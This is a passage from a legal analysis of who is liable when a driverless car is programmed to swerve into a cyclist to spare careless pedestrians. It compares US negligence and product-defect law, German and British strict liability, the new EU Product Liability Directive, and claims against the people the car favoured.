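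The defence also fits a programmed choice badly. According to a case quoted by the Judicial Council of California, the danger must come so suddenly that it deprives the driver of "his power of using reasonable judgment". As with necessity, the developer had months to decide and cannot plead surprise. D'Amato and colleagues think courts should judge programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human ones, which seems right. The defence might fairly cover things the car could not have found out in time, such as whether a pedestrian was about to jump back, but it should not cover the developer's decision to prioritise the larger group.

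The company loses the defence altogether if its own negligence helped cause the emergency. The cyclist can therefore make the pedestrians' strongest argument, that 50 km/h was too fast for a street with people at the kerb.

### Whether the swerve was a design defect

A product liability case requires a defect but not proof of carelessness. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given how severe and how likely the harm is and whether a safer design was feasible. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

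Ordinary people probably have no settled expectations about which of three strangers a driverless car should hit, but they do expect oncoming cars to stay in their own lane. The cyclist could base her claim on that expectation. A court may well find the risk-utility test more suitable than the consumer-expectations test, because it lets a jury compare designs.

The result then depends on which alternative the software is compared with. The company would choose a car that never swerves, and could point to all the people its software had saved by steering into empty lanes. The cyclist should propose a car that swerves only when this endangers nobody who was safe before. That car would also save those people, so the company would have to defend separately the swerves that put somebody new in danger, including the one that injured her.

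If the company had programmed the car to brake and it swerved anyway, she could allege a *manufacturing defect*, meaning that the car departed from its intended design. Cowan gives miscalibrated sensors and corrupted software as examples. She might also argue that the company failed to warn the public. Bay Area Bicycle Law quotes a safety plan in which Waymo told a California regulator that it designs its cars "to be capable of complying with federal, state, and local laws". A company that made such a statement while programming its cars to cross into oncoming traffic would have to explain the discrepancy.

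Hanki also accuses Waymo of battery, an intentional wrong, on the theory that the company was substantially certain its practices would injure cyclists. This theory would probably fail for the cyclist in the worked case, even though the software selected her. The Restatement limits substantial certainty to harm to a particular victim, or to a small group in a limited area, and the developer did not know whom the car would hit, or when. Punitive damages are a more realistic possibility if she can show that the company consciously disregarded the safety of people in her position.

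### Paying without fault in Germany and Great Britain

German law spares the cyclist most of this. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the *keeper* of a motor vehicle, roughly the person or company that runs it for its own purposes, must pay for injuries that arise from its operation. Because the keeper is liable, the absence of a driver changes little. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, mistakenly attribute this liability to the driver, which would leave no one liable under section 7 if the car had no driver.

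The keeper avoids liability only in a case of *force majeure*, and pedestrians stepping into the road are much too ordinary to qualify. The cyclist's claim against the company does not depend on whether the swerve was right. The act caps this liability at €10 million in total for deaths and injuries caused by an autonomous driving function. A victim who needs more has to prove fault or a defect.

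The keeper would also owe the pedestrians compensation if the car had braked and hit them, but a German court reduces damages when the injured person was careless. Suppose each pedestrian's injuries cost €100,000 and the court halves both awards, so the keeper pays €100,000 in total. If the cyclist's worse injuries cost €200,000, the keeper pays twice as much for hitting her. Strict liability therefore gives a fleet operator a financial reason to brake, even though it lets both the cyclist and the pedestrians recover damages.

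This incentive cannot replace a rule. German law does not generally hold children under ten responsible for their part in an accident with a motor vehicle, so a court would not reduce their damages. If the ten schoolchildren were that young, the operator would save money by hitting the cyclist instead. Its insurer will certainly notice the difference, but a company should not decide whom to injure by comparing damages.

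In Great Britain, the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. She has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was negligent. As of April 2024, Part 1 covered only vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State.

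The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. Any dispute about whether the car should have swerved is then between the two companies, and the cyclist need not wait for the result.

The pedestrians would find it harder to show that the car "caused" the accident. If they ran out from behind a parked van and the car braked perfectly, the insurer could argue that they, not the car, caused the accident. The Act also reduces the insurer's liability to the extent that the injured person caused the accident or the damage. Fault can therefore still matter in deciding causation, at least for people who stepped into the car's path.

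### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date forward from 9 December. Cars that reached the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

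The cyclist must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove fault. The directive counts software as a product, so the software rule that steered the car towards her can be the defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This wording covers people other than buyers, so a cyclist can rely on it even if she has never ridden in a driverless car.

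A court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk that injured her. In Germany, she could cite the ordinance on autonomous vehicles, which provides for evasive swerves that endanger nobody outside the car. Her position is weaker elsewhere in the EU, because the approval rules leave the manufacturer to choose between her and the pedestrians. But those rules also require the car to obey national traffic rules, and she could argue that crossing the line breached that requirement. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

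The pedestrians' mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, because the directive rules out reductions for the acts of third parties. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability for defective software under its control by proving that a later update introduced the defect. It can argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence suits an obscure sensor fault much better than a rule the developer wrote on purpose.

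### When the pedestrians sue instead

Suppose the car brakes in its lane and hits the two pedestrians. If it was travelling at a lawful speed, it broke no rule, so they cannot use negligence per se. The company can use the doctrine against them, because they failed to yield. In California, a jury that finds both sides at fault reduces the damages by the pedestrians' share of the fault, so a pedestrian who was 60% to blame recovers 40% of the damages.

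Obeying the code does not prove that the company took reasonable care, because the duty of care goes beyond the written rules. But because the cyclist was in the other lane, the pedestrians would struggle to show that a careful driver would have swerved. They would do better to argue that the car was going too fast, since at 44 km/h it would have stopped in time.

American courts sometimes test such arguments with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of injury multiplied by its gravity. Driving 500 m at 44 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 4.9 s longer. If a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour, the delay costs about 4 cents. If the precaution would prevent an injury costing $1 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that injury exceeds

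0.041 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 24 million

each time the car drives down the street. That is about one such injury in 12 million km on similar streets. The figures are invented, and delays to other traffic would raise the burden, but a fleet operator has the data to do this calculation properly. A jury could reasonably ask why it had not.

Obeying the traffic rules protects the company much less if the other lane is empty. If the car could have missed the pedestrians by crossing the line but hit them instead, its driving probably fell short of reasonable care. In the wet leaves case, a car that kept to the code would hit the pedestrians at 36 km/h instead of 29. They could not recover damages for injuries they would have suffered anyway, so their lawyers would need medical experts to work out how much of the harm came from the extra 7 km/h. That is difficult to prove but not hopeless, and the company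 would have little defence for its software.

The new EU directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. The exemption covers a car that stays in its lane only if the law required it to stay there, and neither the EU approval rules nor German law plainly does so in the wet leaves case. A manufacturer that adopted the stricter rule as company policy could hardly claim that the law required it.

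A recent crash shows how a company might defend itself when its car braked before hitting someone. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a federal investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles after a Waymo car struck a child near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). McGraw Hill's teaching article *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) relays Waymo's account that the child emerged from behind a stopped vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. In a peer-reviewed model that Waymo supplied, a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. McGraw Hill suggests that this evidence could persuade a jury that Waymo was neither negligent nor responsible for a defective product.

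The comparison is strong evidence about how the car braked but weaker evidence about its approach speed. If both the car and the imagined human driver start at 17 mph, the model cannot show whether 17 mph was too fast beside a stopped vehicle near a school.

### What the car's records have to show

In either version of the worked case, most of the evidence belongs to the company. Cowan advises lawyers to demand immediately that it preserve the sensor data, camera video and remote assistance logs. The company will probably object that some of this is a trade secret. Cowan argues that secrecy should not block evidence central to liability, and a court can issue a protective order limiting who may see the material.

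The table lists what the records would need to contain.

| Record | In the worked case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and view of the kerb beforehand | 50 km/h; pedestrians visible or hidden | Did the company help to cause the emergency? |
| Times of detection and braking | Brakes applied 0.2 s after the pedestrians stepped out | Did the sensors and brakes work properly? |
| Manoeuvres considered | Brake in lane; cross the line | Was there a safer alternative? |
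| Rule applied and software version | Protect the larger group | Was the swerve designed or a malfunction? |
| Predicted harm to each person | 6.7 m/s for each pedestrian; 11.7 m/s for the cyclist | Was obeying the code riskier? |

Public crash reports contain little information about how the software chose a manoeuvre. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a July 2026 report in which another car struck a cyclist in Miami Beach and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The report describes how everyone moved and confirms that the automated system was on, but it does not list the manoeuvres the software considered or the harm it predicted. German law requires storage of more data, including the software version, speed and acceleration, but its list also omits rejected manoeuvres and predicted harm.

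About 1.1 s passes between the pedestrians stepping out and the impact, so a log with one entry every half-second would contain only two or three entries from that period and could easily miss the moment when the planner rejected braking. Software that plans directly from camera images may never produce a list of options or apply an explicit rule. Engineers could feed the recorded images back into the same version of the software and vary the scene, for example by removing one pedestrian, to see when it swerves. This would show how the software behaves, but not necessarily why it behaves that way.

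A full record can hurt the company in court. If the log shows that the software predicted a much worse injury for the cyclist and steered towards her anyway, her lawyers will show that entry to the jury. A company might therefore prefer not to record predicted harms. American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence, but they have much less power to penalise it for never creating that evidence.

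The EU directive deals with part of this problem. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, and a court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The disclosure duty does not cover a missing log, but the court may still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. Regulators could close the gap more simply by making the items in the last three rows of the table a condition of approval.

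In California, the police may also send the manufacturer a new kind of notice, which records an officer's view that a car broke a rule. The company can still dispute the violation or argue that it was excused. *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* (Sweat, 2026), a law firm's guide for injured people, therefore goes too far in suggesting that these notices will create "official evidence of fault".

### Lawsuits so far

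Hanki's case is the closest of these lawsuits to the cyclist's because it depends on alleged traffic violations by driverless cars. It does not involve a choice between victims. If the allegations are true, both cars could have avoided the danger by stopping elsewhere. *Wilkins* decided where a passenger could bring a case, not whether Cruise had driven badly.

Cruise also settled with the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco in 2023. Baller Alert cites a Bloomberg report that the company paid between $8 million and $12 million. The first impact may have been hard to avoid, but the car then stopped and could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by not moving again.

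None of these cases concerned an unavoidable choice between people. Settlements also set no precedent, and companies have good reason to settle rather than face a public trial about why their software steered the car into a cyclist instead of someone else.

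## Claims by the injured person against the party the vehicle favoured

Evans and colleagues predict that a car which abandons the traffic code could expose the favoured party to legal action, but they don't say what the claim would be. The favoured party will usually have neither programmed nor steered the car, so it is not obvious what she could have done wrong.

The favoured party could be a passenger, someone whose mistake created the danger, or a bystander. Evans and colleagues seem to have mostly the passenger in mind, since they describe harm to others as an external effect of pursuing the end user's safety. In the worked case, the car favours the two pedestrians who created the danger if it crosses the centre line, and the cyclist, who was only riding in her lane, if it brakes.

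### Why the bystander owes nothing

Suppose the car brakes and the injured pedestrians sue the cyclist. She met her duty to ride carefully, so their only complaint is that they were hurt and she was not.

The law does not shift losses for that reason. *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht*, a German teaching text from the Universität des Saarlandes, says that a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a legal rule moves it to someone else. It lists the usual grounds for such rules as wrongdoing, the risks of a dangerous but permitted activity, a permitted interference with someone's property to avert a danger, and a guarantee or insurance. None of these grounds applies to the cyclist.

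The pedestrians might instead claim unjust enrichment, arguing that she gained at their expense. But her health was no better than before, and nothing passed from them to her. She did avoid hospital bills, but only compared with a collision that she had no duty to undergo.

Whether the car obeyed the traffic code doesn't affect whether the injured person has a claim against the people it spared. Suppose a car's brakes fail as two people cross on a green signal, and it swerves over the centre line to miss them and hits a cyclist. The car has broken the code, and the cyclist has a good claim against the company responsible for it, but she has none against the two pedestrians because they did nothing wrong.

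### Suing the people who caused the danger

The cyclist is in a much better position if the car crosses the line because the pedestrians stepped out carelessly, since she can then sue them for negligence. They should have yielded, and anyone who walks out in front of a moving car can expect it to swerve.

Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1970), decided a similar case. A driver swerved to spare a four-year-old whom someone had prompted to cross the road directly in front of the approaching car. The court held the person who had prompted the child liable for the driver's damage. Liability depended on who had created the danger, regardless of who benefited from the swerve.

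The pedestrians would reply that the car, not they, injured the cyclist. In German courts, someone else's intervention does not automatically break the chain of causation. In a decision translated by the University of Texas School of Law, one court cited two older cases in which a person was hurt trying to stop a badly secured team of horses, and the injury still counted as a consequence of failing to secure them. The court added that this could be true even if the rescuer had no legal or moral duty to step in.

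A person can also be liable for forcing someone into another vehicle's path. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, an annotated list of German traffic cases, includes a 1959 decision about a moped rider. A car came out in front of him, he had to pull out round it, and an oncoming car that was overtaking hit him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held both drivers liable but put most of the blame on the rider, setting the shares of responsibility at 4 for him and 1 for each driver. He could recover 1/(4 + 1), or a fifth of his loss, from either driver alone, but the total from both together was 2/(4 + 2), or a third, rather than two fifths. The cyclist in the worked case did nothing wrong, so her claim would not be reduced for any fault of her own.

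Another BGH case helps the pedestrians more. After a collision, a lorry blocked the road, and impatient drivers went round it over the sidewalk and damaged the paving. The city sued the lorry's side and lost, because the drivers had freely chosen to drive on the sidewalk. The case would have been different if a car had skidded onto the sidewalk while braking to avoid the lorry.

A programmed swerve falls between a skid and an impatient detour, because it is sudden but the developer chose it in advance. A court could reasonably hold the pedestrians partly responsible and assign the larger share to the company.

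If the people who stepped out were small children, the cyclist would probably get nothing from them. The BGH (2004) limited Germany's exemption from liability for children under ten to situations in which the particular dangers of motor traffic overwhelm a child. In that case, a nine-year-old's skateboard had hit a parked car. A child who runs in front of a moving car is much closer to the situation lawmakers had in mind. Section 829 of the German Civil Code sometimes lets a court order a person who is not responsible for their actions to pay on grounds of fairness, but this depends heavily on both sides' circumstances. An adult who should have been watching the child is a more promising defendant.

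### Saving oneself at another's cost

Even a person who acts reasonably may have to pay for harm she causes someone else in saving herself. The best-known American authority is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. No tug would come, and casting off would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each line as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, and a jury put the damage at $500.

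The court agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". If the lines had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. The court compared the crew to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but ought to pay for it when he can.

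Two judges dissented, reasoning that the damage was an inevitable accident and that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. They also thought it could hardly matter whether the crew had used strong ropes from the start or replaced weak ones during the storm. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Action Against Boats or Vessels* still stated the majority's rule in 1947, and the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* later adopted the same principle for damage to property.

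*Vincent* does not help the cyclist much against the passenger or the pedestrians. The shipowner paid because its crew had deliberately held the ship against the dock. In the worked case, the company's software steers the car, and neither the passenger nor the pedestrians do. A passenger in an ordinary driverless taxi is more like someone asleep in a cabin on the *Reynolds*, and nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that such a person would have owed the dock owner anything. The decision is also about property, and a rule that lets people damage a dock if they pay for it does not imply that they may break a cyclist's leg if they pay for that.

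Section 904 of the German Civil Code sets a similar rule for property. Owners must tolerate interference with their property if it is necessary to avert an imminent danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the damage to the property. They can then claim compensation. This rule fits the bus lane case, in which the car scrapes an unoccupied van to avoid hitting two pedestrians. It does not cover the cyclist's injuries because it applies only to property.

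The section doesn't specify who must pay. German courts hold the person who interfered with the property liable, while some scholars would hold the person who benefited liable. On the scholars' view, the pedestrians might owe the van's owner for the scrape just because the car saved them. No other rule here comes closer to what Evans and colleagues predict, but it is an odd case to rest their argument on, because the car was plainly right to enter the bus lane. The van's owner would also find it much easier to claim from the car's keeper.

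### The man who said he was a human shield

*Laidlaw v. Sage* is the closest case to a lawsuit against a favoured party. In December 1891 Henry Norcross entered the New York office of the financier Russell Sage with a bag of dynamite and demanded $1.2 million. William Laidlaw, a clerk who had come on other business, said that Sage took hold of him and moved him between Sage and Norcross. The dynamite exploded, killing Norcross and badly injuring Laidlaw, but Sage survived.

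Laidlaw sued Sage, and a jury awarded him $40,000. New York's highest court overturned the judgment in 1899. It held that Laidlaw had to prove that Sage's action caused injuries he would otherwise have escaped. The dynamite explosion might have caused the same injuries wherever he stood in the room. The court also presumed that what people do in sudden, extreme danger is involuntary. Courts today are more likely to ask whether a person in an emergency acted reasonably, but a plaintiff must still prove causation.

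The cyclist could easily prove causation, because the car would not have hit her if it had braked in its lane. Her claim against the pedestrians is difficult because Laidlaw accused Sage of doing something himself. If Sage had stood still while a bodyguard pulled Laidlaw across, Laidlaw would have had a claim against the bodyguard, and perhaps against Sage as the bodyguard's employer. The pedestrians in the worked case did not put the cyclist in danger or employ the company that did.

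### Paying for an unrequested rescue

Another possible ground exists in German law, where a person who looks after someone else's affairs without being asked can sometimes recover the cost. The German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* requires such a helper to act in the other person's interests and in line with their real or presumed wishes. American courts are much less willing to make people pay for help they did not request.

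The German rule covers some unexpected situations. In one case, a commune whose voluntary fire service had fought fires was entitled in principle to recover its costs from the Federal Railways. In a 1979 decision published by Haufe, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) thought that an engineer hurt while putting up a barrier to mark a hazard might have a claim under the rule, because the barrier also served the defendant's interests.

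The BGH applied the rule to driving in 1962 (BGHZ 38, 270), in the case of a driver who had swerved to avoid a child and injured himself. German lawyers call this the self-sacrifice of the driver, a term that appears in the title of Frank's 1982 article, *Die Selbstaufopferung des Kraftfahrers im Straßenverkehr*. The court held that such a driver can claim from the person he spared only if the accident was unavoidable for him. If it was avoidable, he would have been liable for hitting the child, so in swerving he was looking after his own affairs. A driver whose claim succeeds gets reasonable compensation rather than full damages, because his own car was part of the danger.

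The cyclist can't use this rule, because it rewards people who sacrifice themselves. She did not decide to save the pedestrians or do anything on their behalf. The company's software made the decision, and it sacrificed her safety rather than the company's.

The 1962 rule fits better if the car steers into a wall to spare the pedestrians. The company could then try to recover the cost of its damaged car from them, but a 2002 change in the law made this much harder. Previously, a keeper escaped strict liability if the accident was an unavoidable event. Now only *force majeure* exempts the keeper, so a keeper who swerves round a pedestrian is nearly always protecting itself from liability as well. German lawyers disagree about how much of the 1962 rule survives.

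If the passenger injured by the wall had chosen a setting that puts other people first, her claim against the pedestrians looks better in one respect than a modern driver's would. She was not the keeper of the taxi, so she had no liability of her own to avoid. She would still do better to sue the company. A court might doubt that choosing a setting weeks earlier counts as looking after the affairs of two strangers, and the compensation could be limited. In another case published by Haufe, an appeal court took the view that this kind of claim did not include damages for pain and suffering.

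### A passenger who chose to be protected

An ordinary passenger has done nothing to the person the car hits. The exceptions have little to do with being favoured. A private owner may be liable as the keeper of the car under German law. A person who is supposed to take over from an automated system may be negligent if she does not, but a passenger in a fully driverless taxi has no such duty. Kunz (2018), in a German law exam problem, describes a lorry driver who nods off, misses the system's warnings and is carried towards a junction at full speed.

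If a passenger chooses how the car will treat other people, a court could hold that choice against her. Evans and colleagues regard the choice of a moral profile as one of the "entry points for human control", and they take seriously that a person who owns or rents a car may expect it to favour her. Coca-Vila notes that owners might be able to set a car's crash behaviour themselves and could then be responsible for it.

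One of Coca-Vila's cases is a better test than the worked case, whose passenger is hardly in danger. A car whose brakes have failed can save its only occupant by mounting the pavement, where it will certainly kill a pedestrian. Some writers would allow this because they consider self-preservation ethically neutral and widely accepted. Coca-Vila disagrees, arguing that one person's wish to survive does not entitle her to take another's life.

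Suppose the passenger had selected a setting called "protect occupants first", and that the car would otherwise have stayed on the road. The pedestrian's family could argue that she was negligent, because she knew or should have known that the car might drive at someone to save her. They could also compare her to the crew of the *Reynolds*, who decided to protect the ship even though doing so would damage the dock. She could not say, as Sage could, that she acted on instinct in sudden danger, because she chose the setting at home, before any danger arose.

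Her best reply is that people already buy protection that makes crashes worse for others. A heavy pickup truck protects its occupants and endangers people in smaller cars, but a buyer is not normally liable merely for choosing one. This is a serious argument, but the setting makes the car leave the road and hit a person it would have missed, whereas the truck makes any collision worse for whoever else happens to be in it. Choosing the setting is closer to telling a chauffeur to drive onto the pavement if the choice is between her and the people there.

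Much would depend on what the company told her. If the menu listed only "maximum safety", she had no reason to think she was endangering pedestrians. If it included a warning that the car might leave the road and hit someone, she would struggle to defend her choice. Paying extra does not by itself make her liable, because people pay extra for airbags too, but it may show that she wanted what the setting did. The family must also prove that the setting changed the manoeuvre. Engineers could test this by replaying the recorded scene with the default setting, a kind of evidence Laidlaw never had.

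Such claims are unlikely in Germany and the rest of the EU, where the approval rules forbid cars from putting their passengers first. A manufacturer that offered a setting that did this would itself be breaking the rules, and the passenger could reasonably say she assumed any setting the car offered was legal.

### Whether breaking the code strengthens the claim

A breach of the code helps the injured person against the company. Against the favoured party, its effect depends on what that party did.

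| Favoured party | What a court could hold against them | Effect of the car breaking the code |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Nothing | None |
| Careless pedestrians | Stepping into the road | May weaken the claim |
| Passenger using the default software | Nothing, in most cases | None |
| Passenger who chose a protective setting | Choosing it | Strengthens the claim if she knew the car might break the code |

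In the second row, surprisingly, the worse the car's breach, the easier it is for the pedestrians to blame the company. The pedestrians are responsible for the car's swerve only as far as it was a natural response to what they did. A lawful swerve that clips a parked van is clearly a natural response, but a swerve across the centre line into a cyclist in plain view looks much more like the company's own decision.

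### What is left of the prediction

The company has more money than the pedestrians and wrote the rule that sent the car into the cyclist, so she will almost certainly sue it first. In California, though, she may have a reason to sue the pedestrians as well. Where several people are at fault, each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and other non-economic losses. Suppose her medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000 and a jury values her pain at $300,000. It assigns 70% of the fault to the company and 30% to the pedestrians. She can recover

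$200,000 + 0.7 × $300,000 = $410,000

from the company. The other $90,000 is available only from the pedestrians, if they have it. The company will therefore try to shift blame onto them, whether or not she has sued them. It may also ask them to contribute to what it has paid her. A favoured party could easily end up in court this way, though the person who brings her there may be the company's lawyer.

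The prediction is right about careless pedestrians and plausible about a passenger who knowingly chose to endanger others, but wrong about bystanders and ordinary passengers. Even where it is right, the claim rests on what the favoured person did beforehand, and the same claim could arise even if the car obeyed every traffic rule. If the car lawfully swerved to avoid the pedestrians and hit a parked van, the van's owner could sue the pedestrians for stepping into the road, although nobody would call the car's choice unfair.

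Evans and colleagues could drop the remark about legal action without weakening their case for continued compliance, because their point about fairness doesn't depend on it. If a university admits students by a biased rule, a rejected applicant has a legitimate complaint against the university but not against the student who got the place. Likewise, the cyclist's complaint is that a company injured her on terms she never had a chance to know or accept. Her complaint would be just as strong if the people the company spared were penniless, or children, or entirely blameless.
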